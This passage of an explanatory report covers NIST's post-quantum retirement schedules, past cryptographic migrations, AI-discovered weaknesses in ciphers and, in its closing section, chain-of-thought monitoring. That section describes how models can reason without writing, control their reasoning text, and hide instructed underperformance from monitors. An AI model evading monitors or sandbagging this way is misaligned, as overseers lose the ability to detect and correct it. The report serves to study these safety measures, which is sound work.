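The comparison also depends on what it costs to be early or late. Suppose an organization would save $1 million by starting a year later, but this would leave another year of traffic under the old encryption, and it would lose $20 million if someone could read that traffic. Starting now is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the machine will arrive while the traffic is still sensitive. Someone who puts the chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should both start now. If delay would save $10 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and only the second person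 should start now. A rough forecast is enough only when being late is much more expensive than being early.

If the machine is three years away (Z = 3) and the changeover takes five years (Y = 5), starting now is still right, but a five-year timetable is too slow. For the last two years of it, the organization would have to disconnect systems or accept logins that an attacker could forge.

NIST's dates are deadlines for finishing a migration rather than starting one, and any such deadline rests on an assumption about Z, stated or not. A system that completes its migration at the end of 2035 fully protects 10-year secrets only if the machine arrives no earlier than the end of 2045. If it arrived at the end of 2040, the last of those secrets would be readable during their final five years, even though the organization had met its deadline. For priority systems that finish by the end of 2030,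 the corresponding date is the end of 2040.

The 2035 date appears to come mainly from an estimate of Y, the time migration would take. In the discussion of Moody's announcement, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein quoted the White House's goal of moving as many systems as possible "within a decade of the publication of the initial set of standards". NIST published those standards in August 2024, and a decade later is 2034. The White House counted forward from the replacement rather than back from the predicted arrival of a quantum computer, which it could do because it expected the replacement soon. Without a replacement, nobody could have estimated how long migration would take, and the government would have had no starting point for a date.

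NIST also openly weighs the burden a retirement date imposes. Barker and Roginsky proposed retiring the 224-bit hash functions at the end of 2030 and asked reviewers whether that would be too hard on the people who build and use them. Their question was about Y and its burden, not about when anyone expected to break the functions.

### How earlier retirements went

If retirement dates depend mainly on migration time, the most useful evidence is how long past migrations took and how far they overran their schedules. NIST has retired several widely used methods since 2005 and changed most of the original dates.

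| Method and use | First end date | Actual end date | Reason for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with 1,024 bits, for signing | End of 2010 | End of 2013 | Factoring was getting cheaper |
| SHA-1, for signing | End of 2010 | End of 2013 | Attack published in 2005 |
| Triple DES with two keys, for encryption | End of 2010 | End of 2015 | Too little security strength |
| Triple DES with three keys, for encryption | End of 2030 | End of 2023 | Small blocks leak information |
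| SHA-1, for remaining uses | End of 2030 | Still to come | Known weakness |

RSA with a 1,024-bit key has about 80 bits of security strength. NIST's 2005 guideline on key management accepted that level only through 2010, because ordinary computers and factoring methods kept improving. The forecast was sensible, since in December 2009 an international team factored a 768-bit number and estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder to factor. The team recommended phasing out 1,024-bit keys within three to four years.

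Many products and certificates still used 1,024-bit keys as the deadline approached. NIST published the first edition of its guideline on transitions in January 2011, just after the deadline, and classed 1,024-bit signing as deprecated until the end of 2013. The extra three years did no known harm. The 896-bit number that Weis factored in 2026 is still shorter than a 1,024-bit key. Barker and Roginsky still allow people to check old signatures made with these keys, as legacy use.

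SHA-1 is closer to the quantum case because researchers found its weakness years before anyone could exploit it. SHA-1 is a hash function that reduces a document to a 160-bit fingerprint, and a signer signs that fingerprint instead of the whole document. If an attacker can find two documents with the same fingerprint, called a *collision*, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many to carry out at the time, but the method showed the design was weaker than people had thought.

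In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010. In January 2011 it moved the date to the end of 2013, in the same guideline that extended the use of 1,024-bit RSA. In February 2017, a little over three years after the ban took effect, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The original date would have left a margin of a little over six years, so the extension cut the safety margin by about half.

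The ban also did not end all use of SHA-1. The main web browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates until 2017, around the time of the collision. SHA-1 is still permitted in some protocols that use it with a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message, and finding a collision does not break that check. Barker and Roginsky's draft deprecates these uses until the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 attack, and disallows them for new data afterwards.

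NIST did not keep to its original schedule for Triple DES, which applies an older cipher, DES, three times because DES's 56-bit key had become short enough to guess by trying every possible key. The two-key version was due to end in 2010, but NIST allowed limited use until 2015. The stronger three-key version was due to last until 2030.

The three-key version has another weakness, which longer keys can't fix. It encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits, and after about 34 gigabytes under one key, two encrypted blocks are likely to be identical. An eavesdropper who spots such a pair learns something about the underlying data. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this to recover a login token from several hundred gigabytes of web traffic. In 2017 NIST cut the amount of data that could be encrypted under one key to 8 megabytes, and in 2019 it announced that encryption with triple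 DES would end after 2023. Barker and Roginsky list triple DES as disallowed for encryption and as legacy use for decryption, so NIST kept this date.

Triple DES matters for the precedent because NIST moved its retirement seven years earlier. In the discussion of Moody's announcement, Ounsworth complained that the 2024 draft gave NIST no way to move its dates earlier if quantum computing advanced faster than expected. The draft did not describe a procedure for this, but NIST had already moved the Triple DES date without one. That was an easy case because AES had been available as a replacement since 2001 and nearly every new product supported it.

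These cases also give rough values for Y. SHA-1 signing ended a little over 11 years after SHA-1's successors were published in 2002, and triple DES ended 22 years after AES. Moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit RSA took eight years from the 2005 guideline, even though it required no new algorithm. The triple DES figure probably overstates how long a migration has to take, since for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. But all of these periods end when a rule took effect, and some systems kept using the old methods after that.

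The time from the first post-quantum standards to the end of 2035 is also a little over 11 years. NIST is therefore allowing about as long to replace all public-key cryptography as federal agencies took to stop signing with a single hash function. Moody and colleagues call the current transition "unprecedented in scale", but add that people are far more aware of it than of earlier ones. That awareness should help, but given this record, some agencies will probably finish late.

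### The softening of the 2031 date

NIST has already relaxed one date in the present schedule by changing the planned 2031 ban on 112-bit public-key methods to deprecation. Barker and Roginsky proposed the change in October 2024, a few weeks before the draft schedule for post-quantum migration came out.

Barker and Roginsky wanted to spare organizations a second migration, and they saw no sign that 112-bit methods were about to become insecure. If practical attacks appeared, NIST would require 128 bits. They also advised careful users to consider moving to 128 bits on the original date. The relaxation therefore depended on a stated condition, which the extension of 1,024-bit RSA had lacked.

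Changing one retirement date can create a mismatch with the dates for related methods. Paulo Barreto noticed that the draft would disallow 112-bit symmetric methods, which he took to include 224-bit hash functions, in 2030 but allow the elliptic-curve signatures used with those hashes until 2035. The two rules do not contradict each other, because signers can use these curves with a longer hash. But a product with the shorter hash built in would lose approval five years before its signature method did.

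Mike Gardiner had asked for a stage between acceptable and disallowed for the stronger methods too, and the final version that Ivezic describes has one. The history of 1,024-bit RSA suggests why such a stage is useful. NIST had to improvise one in 2011, after agencies had missed the deadline. The new schedule includes it from the start, so it already covers an organization that is late in 2031, and someone there has to accept the risk.

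Deprecation also has costs. Mattsson, summarizing Ericsson's formal comments on the draft in January 2025, warned that deprecation would also apply to equipment already in use, much of which nobody can update. He wrote that to use only acceptable cryptography, an organization would have to replace almost all of its hardware before 2031, and asked whether the Department of Commerce had analysed the economic consequences. Organizations can avoid that expense by accepting the risk, but if most do so without looking closely, the first date will have changed little in practice.

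### What auditors found in 2026

GAO published its assessment of agencies' preparations on 6 October 2026. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) covers 24 agencies, ranging from large cabinet departments to small independent bodies. The auditors looked for three practices, which they based on instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB):

1. keeping an annual inventory of systems that use vulnerable cryptography
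2. identifying the money needed to replace it
3. testing post-quantum cryptography to make sure it works in the agency's own systems

None of the 24 agencies had fully carried out all three. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that only one had fully carried out any of them. Most inventories left out some high-impact systems or high-value assets, which have the earliest deadlines. Some also lacked basic details, such as a machine's operating system.

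GAO attributes the gaps partly to a shortage of people who understand cryptography. Agencies also had no settled process for building inventories or estimating costs, and no plans for testing. FedScoop also mentions a lack of automated tools. It cites one department whose unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices, which is too many to check by hand. Vulnerable cryptography may also be inside a purchased product whose code the buyer has never seen.

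The auditors made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part and seven took no position. One disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Department of the Interior did not respond.

These findings were already old when published, because the audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025 and GAO then spent a year preparing a public version of its sensitive report. The June 2026 order and memorandum came after the audit ended, so agencies may have improved since. The Office of the National Cyber Director also told GAO that it had always expected the inventories to become more detailed each year, so an incomplete inventory in 2025 was not necessarily a failure.

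Even so, the instructions behind the three practices date from 2022, and nearly three years later most agencies could not list all of their most important vulnerable systems. Listing them is the easiest part of the work. More recently, Rosa Underwood, a cybersecurity adviser at the General Services Administration, said that agencies range from partly prepared to not prepared at all, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*.

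### What a date achieves when agencies are late

A deadline does not protect data by itself, because any delay in meeting it adds to Y in Mosca's inequality. If the clinic's five-year migration overran by three years, as the retirement of 1,024-bit RSA did, the clinic's exposure would grow from six years to nine, and its margin for signatures would shrink from four years to one. A five-year overrun, like that of two-key triple DES, would use up the margin and let attackers forge signatures for a year. A careful planner would therefore add the usual overrun to Y before choosing a date.

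But the earlier deadlines did prompt people to switch. Agencies stopped signing with SHA-1 three years after the deadline, but still three years before the collision. It is hard to know what would have happened without a deadline, but the uses of SHA-1 that had no early deadline are still permitted in 2026. The comparison is imperfect because those uses were also less dangerous.

Intermediate steps before a retirement date also make it possible to see early who is behind. In 2010, the extension became official only after the deadline had passed. In the current migration, GAO auditors found the gaps more than five years before the first deadline for post-quantum key establishment, which left agencies time to hire people and request funding. GAO could find the gaps this early because OMB had required an annual inventory. If the only requirement had been a 2035 deadline, the auditors would have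 had almost nothing to check in 2025.

Dates also influence people outside the government. Sophie Schmieg of Google remarked that NIST had no normative power over a toaster unless its maker wanted to sell it to the government. Jacob Alperin-Sheriff replied that NIST did have normative power but not legal power. Mattsson's account of Ericsson supports Alperin-Sheriff. Mattsson expected the 2035 date to push telecom and most other industries towards hybrid schemes, because companies would have to use the first post-quantum software available and did not yet trust it on its own. In that case the date changed engineering decisions within a day of the draft's publication, and created a new risk by rushing immature code into products.

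Repeated extensions could weaken this effect. A supplier that remembers the 2010 deadline being extended might reasonably plan on another three years after 2035. NIST can make this less likely by stating in advance what would justify a change, as Barker and Roginsky did for 112-bit keys.

For an agency that is already late, a retirement date is most immediately useful for deciding what to buy. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. GovCIO Media & Research reports that General Services Administration officials are starting to write post-quantum requirements into federal purchasing. An agency can follow such a rule before it finishes its inventory, and it will not have to replace the routers it buys with upgradable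 cryptography in 2035.

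## Cryptography that came into doubt before its retirement date

A retirement date protects people only if nothing breaks the method sooner. NIST chose its dates for RSA and elliptic curves with quantum computers in mind, and careful planners leave some margin in case those computers arrive earlier than expected. But someone might also break the same methods on ordinary hardware, and planners have no expected date for that.

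Z in Mosca's inequality is really the time until the first successful attack of any kind. Suppose a planner estimates a 20% chance that a quantum computer breaks a method by a certain year. If there is also an independent 10% chance that someone finds a mathematical shortcut by then, the method survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance of a break is 28%. The mathematical risk is harder to estimate, because engineers can track the size and error rate of quantum machines from year to year, while a mathematical discovery may come with no visible progress beforehand. Twelve years passed between the first serious attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, but more recent cases came with much less warning.

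### Two replacements that failed

NIST has set no retirement date for the post-quantum methods, although two of their competitors have already failed.

SIKE was a key-establishment method based on maps between elliptic curves. Its keys were unusually small for a post-quantum method, and the idea behind it had survived 11 years of study. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of evaluation along with three other candidates. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack. Their program recovered a secret key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The largest version took about 21 hours, so longer keys did not solve the problem. SIKE's designers soon advised people not to use it.

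The attack on SIKE needed no quantum computer, so a forecast of quantum hardware would not have helped predict it. Some of the mathematics behind the attack had been published in 1997. The harm was small because hardly anyone relied on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some live web traffic in 2019, but only in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve key exchange. NIST also still had candidates based on unrelated mathematics, and in March 2025 it chose one of them, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

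HAWK was a candidate digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic.

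Because strength is an exponent, halving it cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. For a method with 128 bits of strength, the work would fall from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, which is close to what the SHA-1 collision took in 2017.

Both methods failed while they were still candidates, when a failure does the least harm, and NIST holds long public competitions partly for this reason. But the HAWK case makes it harder to judge how much confidence a long review justifies. Cryptographers trust a method more the longer it has resisted attack, which works only if each year of review involves roughly the same amount of effort. If a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years, a method's record of survival is weaker evidence about its future, though one case doesn't establish how much weaker.

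### The lattice papers of 30 November

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main replacements, came under scrutiny next. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours in November, including false claims that RSA had been broken. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from an internal research version of Claude. Three support the security of lattice methods, and the fourth describes a quantum method for attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

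CIRG, the group of cryptographers who reviewed the results before publication, estimated that the method would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the lowest security levels of the two standards. By comparison, guessing a 256-bit symmetric key would take at most 2²⁵⁶ tries. Computer scientists call such a method *galactic*, meaning that it has an advantage in theory but needs too much computation to be useful. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) likewise estimated that the method would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that do not exist.

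The papers matter more for the long term. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a repeating structure, which keeps the keys small but may give an attacker something to exploit. CIRG found no improved quantum attack on less structured lattices, and no new attack on either kind using ordinary computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic's view that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". CIRG expected researchers to reduce the resources the attack needs, but left open whether they could ever make it practical. It advised organizations to use the highest security level their systems support.

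A real break of ML-KEM would have been far more damaging than the failure of SIKE. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network. Most of that traffic combines ML-KEM with an older method, which would still protect it from attacks by ordinary computers if ML-KEM were broken.

### The findings that nobody has published

Two days later, on 2 December, the US government warned of a separate problem. NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly.

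The NSA separately told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their migration to post-quantum methods. According to Matishak and Martin, the guidance directs operators to find and remove several methods that the NSA does not approve for those systems, including some commonly used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Systems that cannot yet run post-quantum methods may temporarily use a larger version of an older method, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods on its list.

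Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day. The mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

At first, outsiders could not tell whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Late on 3 December, NIST said in its own statement that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to accelerate their planned transitions aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems. According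 to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST also promised to release a more aggressive deprecation timeline soon.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared up the confusion in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government had been referring to these discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

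| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | A research version of Claude at Anthropic | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What the public has | Four full papers, since 30 November | Confirmation that the findings exist, since 2 December |
| Methods affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | Some deployed methods, but none of NIST's post-quantum standards |
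| Quantum computer needed | Yes | Not public |
| Cost of an attack | Far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations | Not public |

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a slightly different account. He reports that Google had also told the government of faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent than the other two. The companies had not cracked encryption, he writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the joint statement if the weaknesses reduce the computing power an attack needs but still leave that amount large. Cryptographers often call a method broken once anyone finds an attack that beats the designers' security claims, even if nobody could run the attack in practice.

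### What people have inferred

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. According to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), they also left out which algorithms are affected, whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, and what an attack would cost.

In its guidance, the NSA wants operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, the most common of them, but it still accepts the larger curve P-384 and RSA for some purposes. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from this that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts the inference because the NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so it would probably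 have listed the same methods without any new attack.

Others have offered fragments. Soghoian collects several of them:

- Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, and cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
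- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories, which he took to describe a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

Hurst seems right that the guidance proves little. Google's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. On 3 December it announced that Chrome would reject certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, while still accepting those that use RSA. NIST rates P-256 as stronger than RSA with a 2,048-bit key, so by that rating Google is removing the stronger method first. It may have had practical reasons, such as how many authorities still depend on each kind of key. But VandeHei names Google among the companies that reported progress to the NSA, so its engineers may also know something the public doesn't. A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore only a reasonable guess.

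If the guess is right, it also affects hybrids. The usual hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM with an exchange on Curve25519, another 256-bit curve. The session would stay secure as long as ML-KEM does, but the curve would offer less protection if ML-KEM turned out to have a flaw. Within a few days of the lattice papers, which slightly weakened long-term confidence in ML-KEM, people also had reason to wonder about Curve25519.

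### The dates that moved

Several organizations brought their own deadlines forward within days.

| Organization | What it will do | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys in Chrome | NIST accepts P-256 through 2030 | 15 March 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Become fully post-quantum | 2029 | 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
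| NIST | Revise its deprecation timeline | After 2030 | Not yet announced |

Google's date is the nearest and most precise. A *certificate authority* is an organization that vouches for websites by signing their certificates with its own key. To check a site, the browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate up to an authority it already trusts. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning if any authority in the chain uses a P-256 key.

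Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired web certificates were under such authorities. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline anyway, so most sites will make the change at a routine renewal, and the authorities will have to do most of the work. Hurst adds that Chrome will not test the key in a site's own certificate for now, and that the rule does not cover private authorities an organization sets up for itself.

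Starting with the certificate authorities makes sense because an attacker who recovered an authority's key could issue convincing certificates for any site, not just impersonate one. There are also far fewer authorities than websites, so Google can contact all of them, and says it has.

Chrome's rule does not move certificates to post-quantum cryptography. The new certificates will come from authorities that use P-384 or RSA, and Shor's algorithm would break both, so the change adds little protection against the threat NIST had in mind when it set its schedule. It helps mainly if someone finds a better attack on the smaller curve. Google could not have switched directly to post-quantum certificates by March because the format it plans to use, Merkle Tree Certificates, is still in testing. Google hopes authorities can offer it very early in 2027.

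In April, Cloudflare (2026) accelerated its plan, aiming to finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, because new research suggested that migration was needed much sooner than expected. In December, Cloudflare (2026) brought the date forward by another two years, citing AI-accelerated research. Post-quantum encryption had been available to its customers since 2022, and most of the remaining work was on authentication.

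These are promises, and earlier migrations usually finished late. But all four companies control most of the software they have to change. A hospital with equipment from dozens of suppliers could not bring its date forward by two years in one announcement.

### Criticism of the secrecy

It is normal in computer security to withhold an attack until people can defend themselves, but the public usually learns which product has the flaw as soon as a fix is available. Here the government and the companies have told everyone to hurry without naming any affected algorithm.

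Soghoian, who works on privacy and cybersecurity, objects that people are left to rely on rumours. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its statement, and the confidence it expressed seems to cover only the published lattice work. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. He fears that panic will lead to an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems will go down while engineers change them.

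The secrecy also interferes with NIST's system of statuses, because the owner of data protected by a deprecated method cannot assess a risk that nobody will describe. P-256 is still acceptable at the end of 2026, but NIST is reassessing its older standards, and a bank that relies on P-256 does not yet know whether to replace it next month or next year.

There are good reasons to keep the details secret. Publishing a practical attack would expose every system that had not yet migrated. Even naming the algorithm could help attackers, because a problem is easier to work on once people know it has a solution. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the companies' work, but that is a stronger reason to improve the companies' security than to keep the details from the public.

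VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the companies to pause the research, and was unsure whether all of them had. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a later Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their work, and that the NSA may require security clearances for such research and a first look at any findings. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry representatives and independent experts object that such controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI point to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

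Goldwasser's argument depends on how close the adversaries are. If a rival laboratory is a few months behind, a pause gives defenders a few months at most, but also prevents them from finding the next weakness first. If the discovery needed a model that nobody else will have for years, a pause could help a great deal. The attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000, which makes the shorter estimate more plausible, but nobody outside the companies and the government knows what the new findings cost.

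Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Anthropic handled the lattice papers similarly. It showed them to CIRG and the government, then published them, and CIRG explained within a day why nobody needed to panic. Reassuring people was easy because the attack was harmless in practice. For a more dangerous finding, independent reviewers could still confirm which methods to replace first without explaining how to attack them.

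### Whether the schedule failed

NIST's final timetable left P-256 fully acceptable for another four years. Thirty-six days after NIST published it, the government warned of discoveries that affected cryptography in current use, and the next day NIST promised a new timetable. On this evidence the schedule failed, because NIST had watched only for threats from quantum computers and this one came from another source.

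The 2024 draft would have done worse, because it ranked P-256 above 2,048-bit RSA and kept P-256 fully acceptable for five years longer than RSA. If P-256 is the method in trouble, that ranking was backwards. Bits of strength are based on the best published attack, so they don't account for attacks that nobody has published yet.

It is also unclear what the people who wrote NIST's timetable knew in October. VandeHei reports that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer, and that the companies informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The news may not yet have reached the people who wrote the timetable, or they may have known but been unable to change the dates without revealing why. If they knew, the failure was less in their forecasting than in relying on a public schedule they could not openly correct.

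Hurst's account of what to do next suggests a more favourable reading. He recommends speeding up the migration already planned and making sure that operators can change algorithms again without an outage. That advice is useful only because a plan existed. The standards had been final since August 2024, and most browser traffic to Cloudflare already used ML-KEM. The NSA could tell operators what to install as well as what to avoid. In its October press release, NIST had also offered its new report as a resource for technology providers drawing up their own road maps. If researchers had found the same weaknesses in 2015, operators would have had no standard replacement to adopt.

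This was partly luck, because the preparations were meant for quantum computers and help against the new findings because the replacements depend on different mathematics. If the companies had found a practical attack on lattices instead, everyone following the same plans would have been moving to the weaker method. HQC and SLH-DSA are backups for that case, and hybrids would have limited the damage, but engineers have deployed neither backup nearly as widely as ML-KEM.

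The favourable reading also fits some systems much better than others. Most of the work on key exchange for the web was done before the warning came, but work on signatures had barely begun, which is why Google is moving authorities to a larger elliptic curve and RSA for now. Federal agencies had even less work under way to accelerate. Most of those that GAO audited had incomplete inventories, and an agency cannot replace systems it has not found, even if NIST changes the date.

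On balance, the years of preparation mattered much more than the dates. Standards and working software were still useful after the forecast behind the schedule proved incomplete, while the dates for P-256 needed revising within weeks. But the deadlines were one reason that companies and agencies prepared at all, so the effects of the preparation and the dates are hard to separate entirely.

The schedule had one avoidable gap, which Mike Ounsworth pointed out in 2024. It had no agreed procedure for bringing dates forward, which NIST now has to do. Until NIST publishes the new timetable, the owner of a P-256 key has to choose between three deadlines. NIST still accepts the key until the end of 2030, Chrome will reject it in March 2027 if it belongs to a public certificate authority, and the NSA wants it out of national security systems immediately.

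## AI safety techniques that depend on limits in what models can do

Several AI safety techniques depend on something a model cannot do, much as RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only if the model cannot work out a hard plan without writing it down. A test of behaviour is useful only if the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it. Developers' argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous depends on tests that would reveal a dangerous ability. Training a model on the judgments of people or weaker models requires those judges to recognise a bad answer. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on all these assumptions, though to very different degrees.

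### Chain-of-thought monitoring

When developers train a reasoning model, they usually reward the result and don't grade the written reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. If a monitor reading this text, typically another language model, flags something suspicious, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send the case to a person.

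Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a harmful plan might appear in a model's written reasoning. The model may have a habit of reasoning in writing, or it may be unable to do the task without it. The second reason is a much better basis for a safety argument, because a habit can change with the next round of training.

Models have to write out long chains of reasoning because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed series of layers in one direction. Later layers can send a result back to earlier ones only by writing a token, which is then fed in at the first layer. If a network has 100 layers and each does one step of a calculation, it can do 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. A plan with 10,000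 steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text many times.

People also have to understand what the model writes. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in their usual meanings, but nothing in the design forces them to. Some harmful acts need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious ones require long reasoning, but leave open whether all of them do.

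*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need the written reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must match the model's computation. The monitor must notice harmful plans in the reasoning, and reading it must reveal more than watching the model's actions would. A mismatch between the reasoning and the computation is especially hard to see. For example, a model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers check for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and seeing whether the written reasoning mentions using it.

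*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) defines *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Its proposed score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when cheating is rare. If one run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its score is 0.

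Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, had not made monitoring materially worse. They saw no particular cause for worry in the trends. They also found that replacing a larger model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer improves monitorability, though it takes more computing power for similar ability.

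Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
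| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor of reasoning alone catches deliberate underperformance that OpenAI told the model to hide, on one set of questions | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The first row gives a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes one way to estimate it. Models had to answer maths problems immediately, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical entrant in a school mathematics competition would take to solve each one. UK AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems. Even half that figure would be over four times Sol's.

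A model with this ability might be able to do a task that takes a person half an hour of thought without leaving anything for the monitor to read. But solving contest problems is different from sabotage, and nobody has shown how the time a person needs for school mathematics relates to the time they would need to plan an attack.

The second and third rows measure *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions such as writing its reasoning only in lowercase letters. A model with good control could presumably also keep incriminating thoughts out of the text, though it might not do so. OpenAI found in an earlier study that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew about the monitor, and that their control declined with further training. In Astra, control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is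 fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the text of the reasoning and that changes to the network's design are not responsible.

When nobody asked Astra to hide anything, most of the drop in monitorability came from its reasoning being shorter or sometimes missing entirely. When OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, although Astra remained harder to monitor in a few test settings.

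Models still seem to need to write out their reasoning for harder tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems secretly while doing ordinary programming, and chose problems that Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve. A monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did always noticed. So the assumption has not failed outright, but it covers a smaller range of tasks than it did a year ago.

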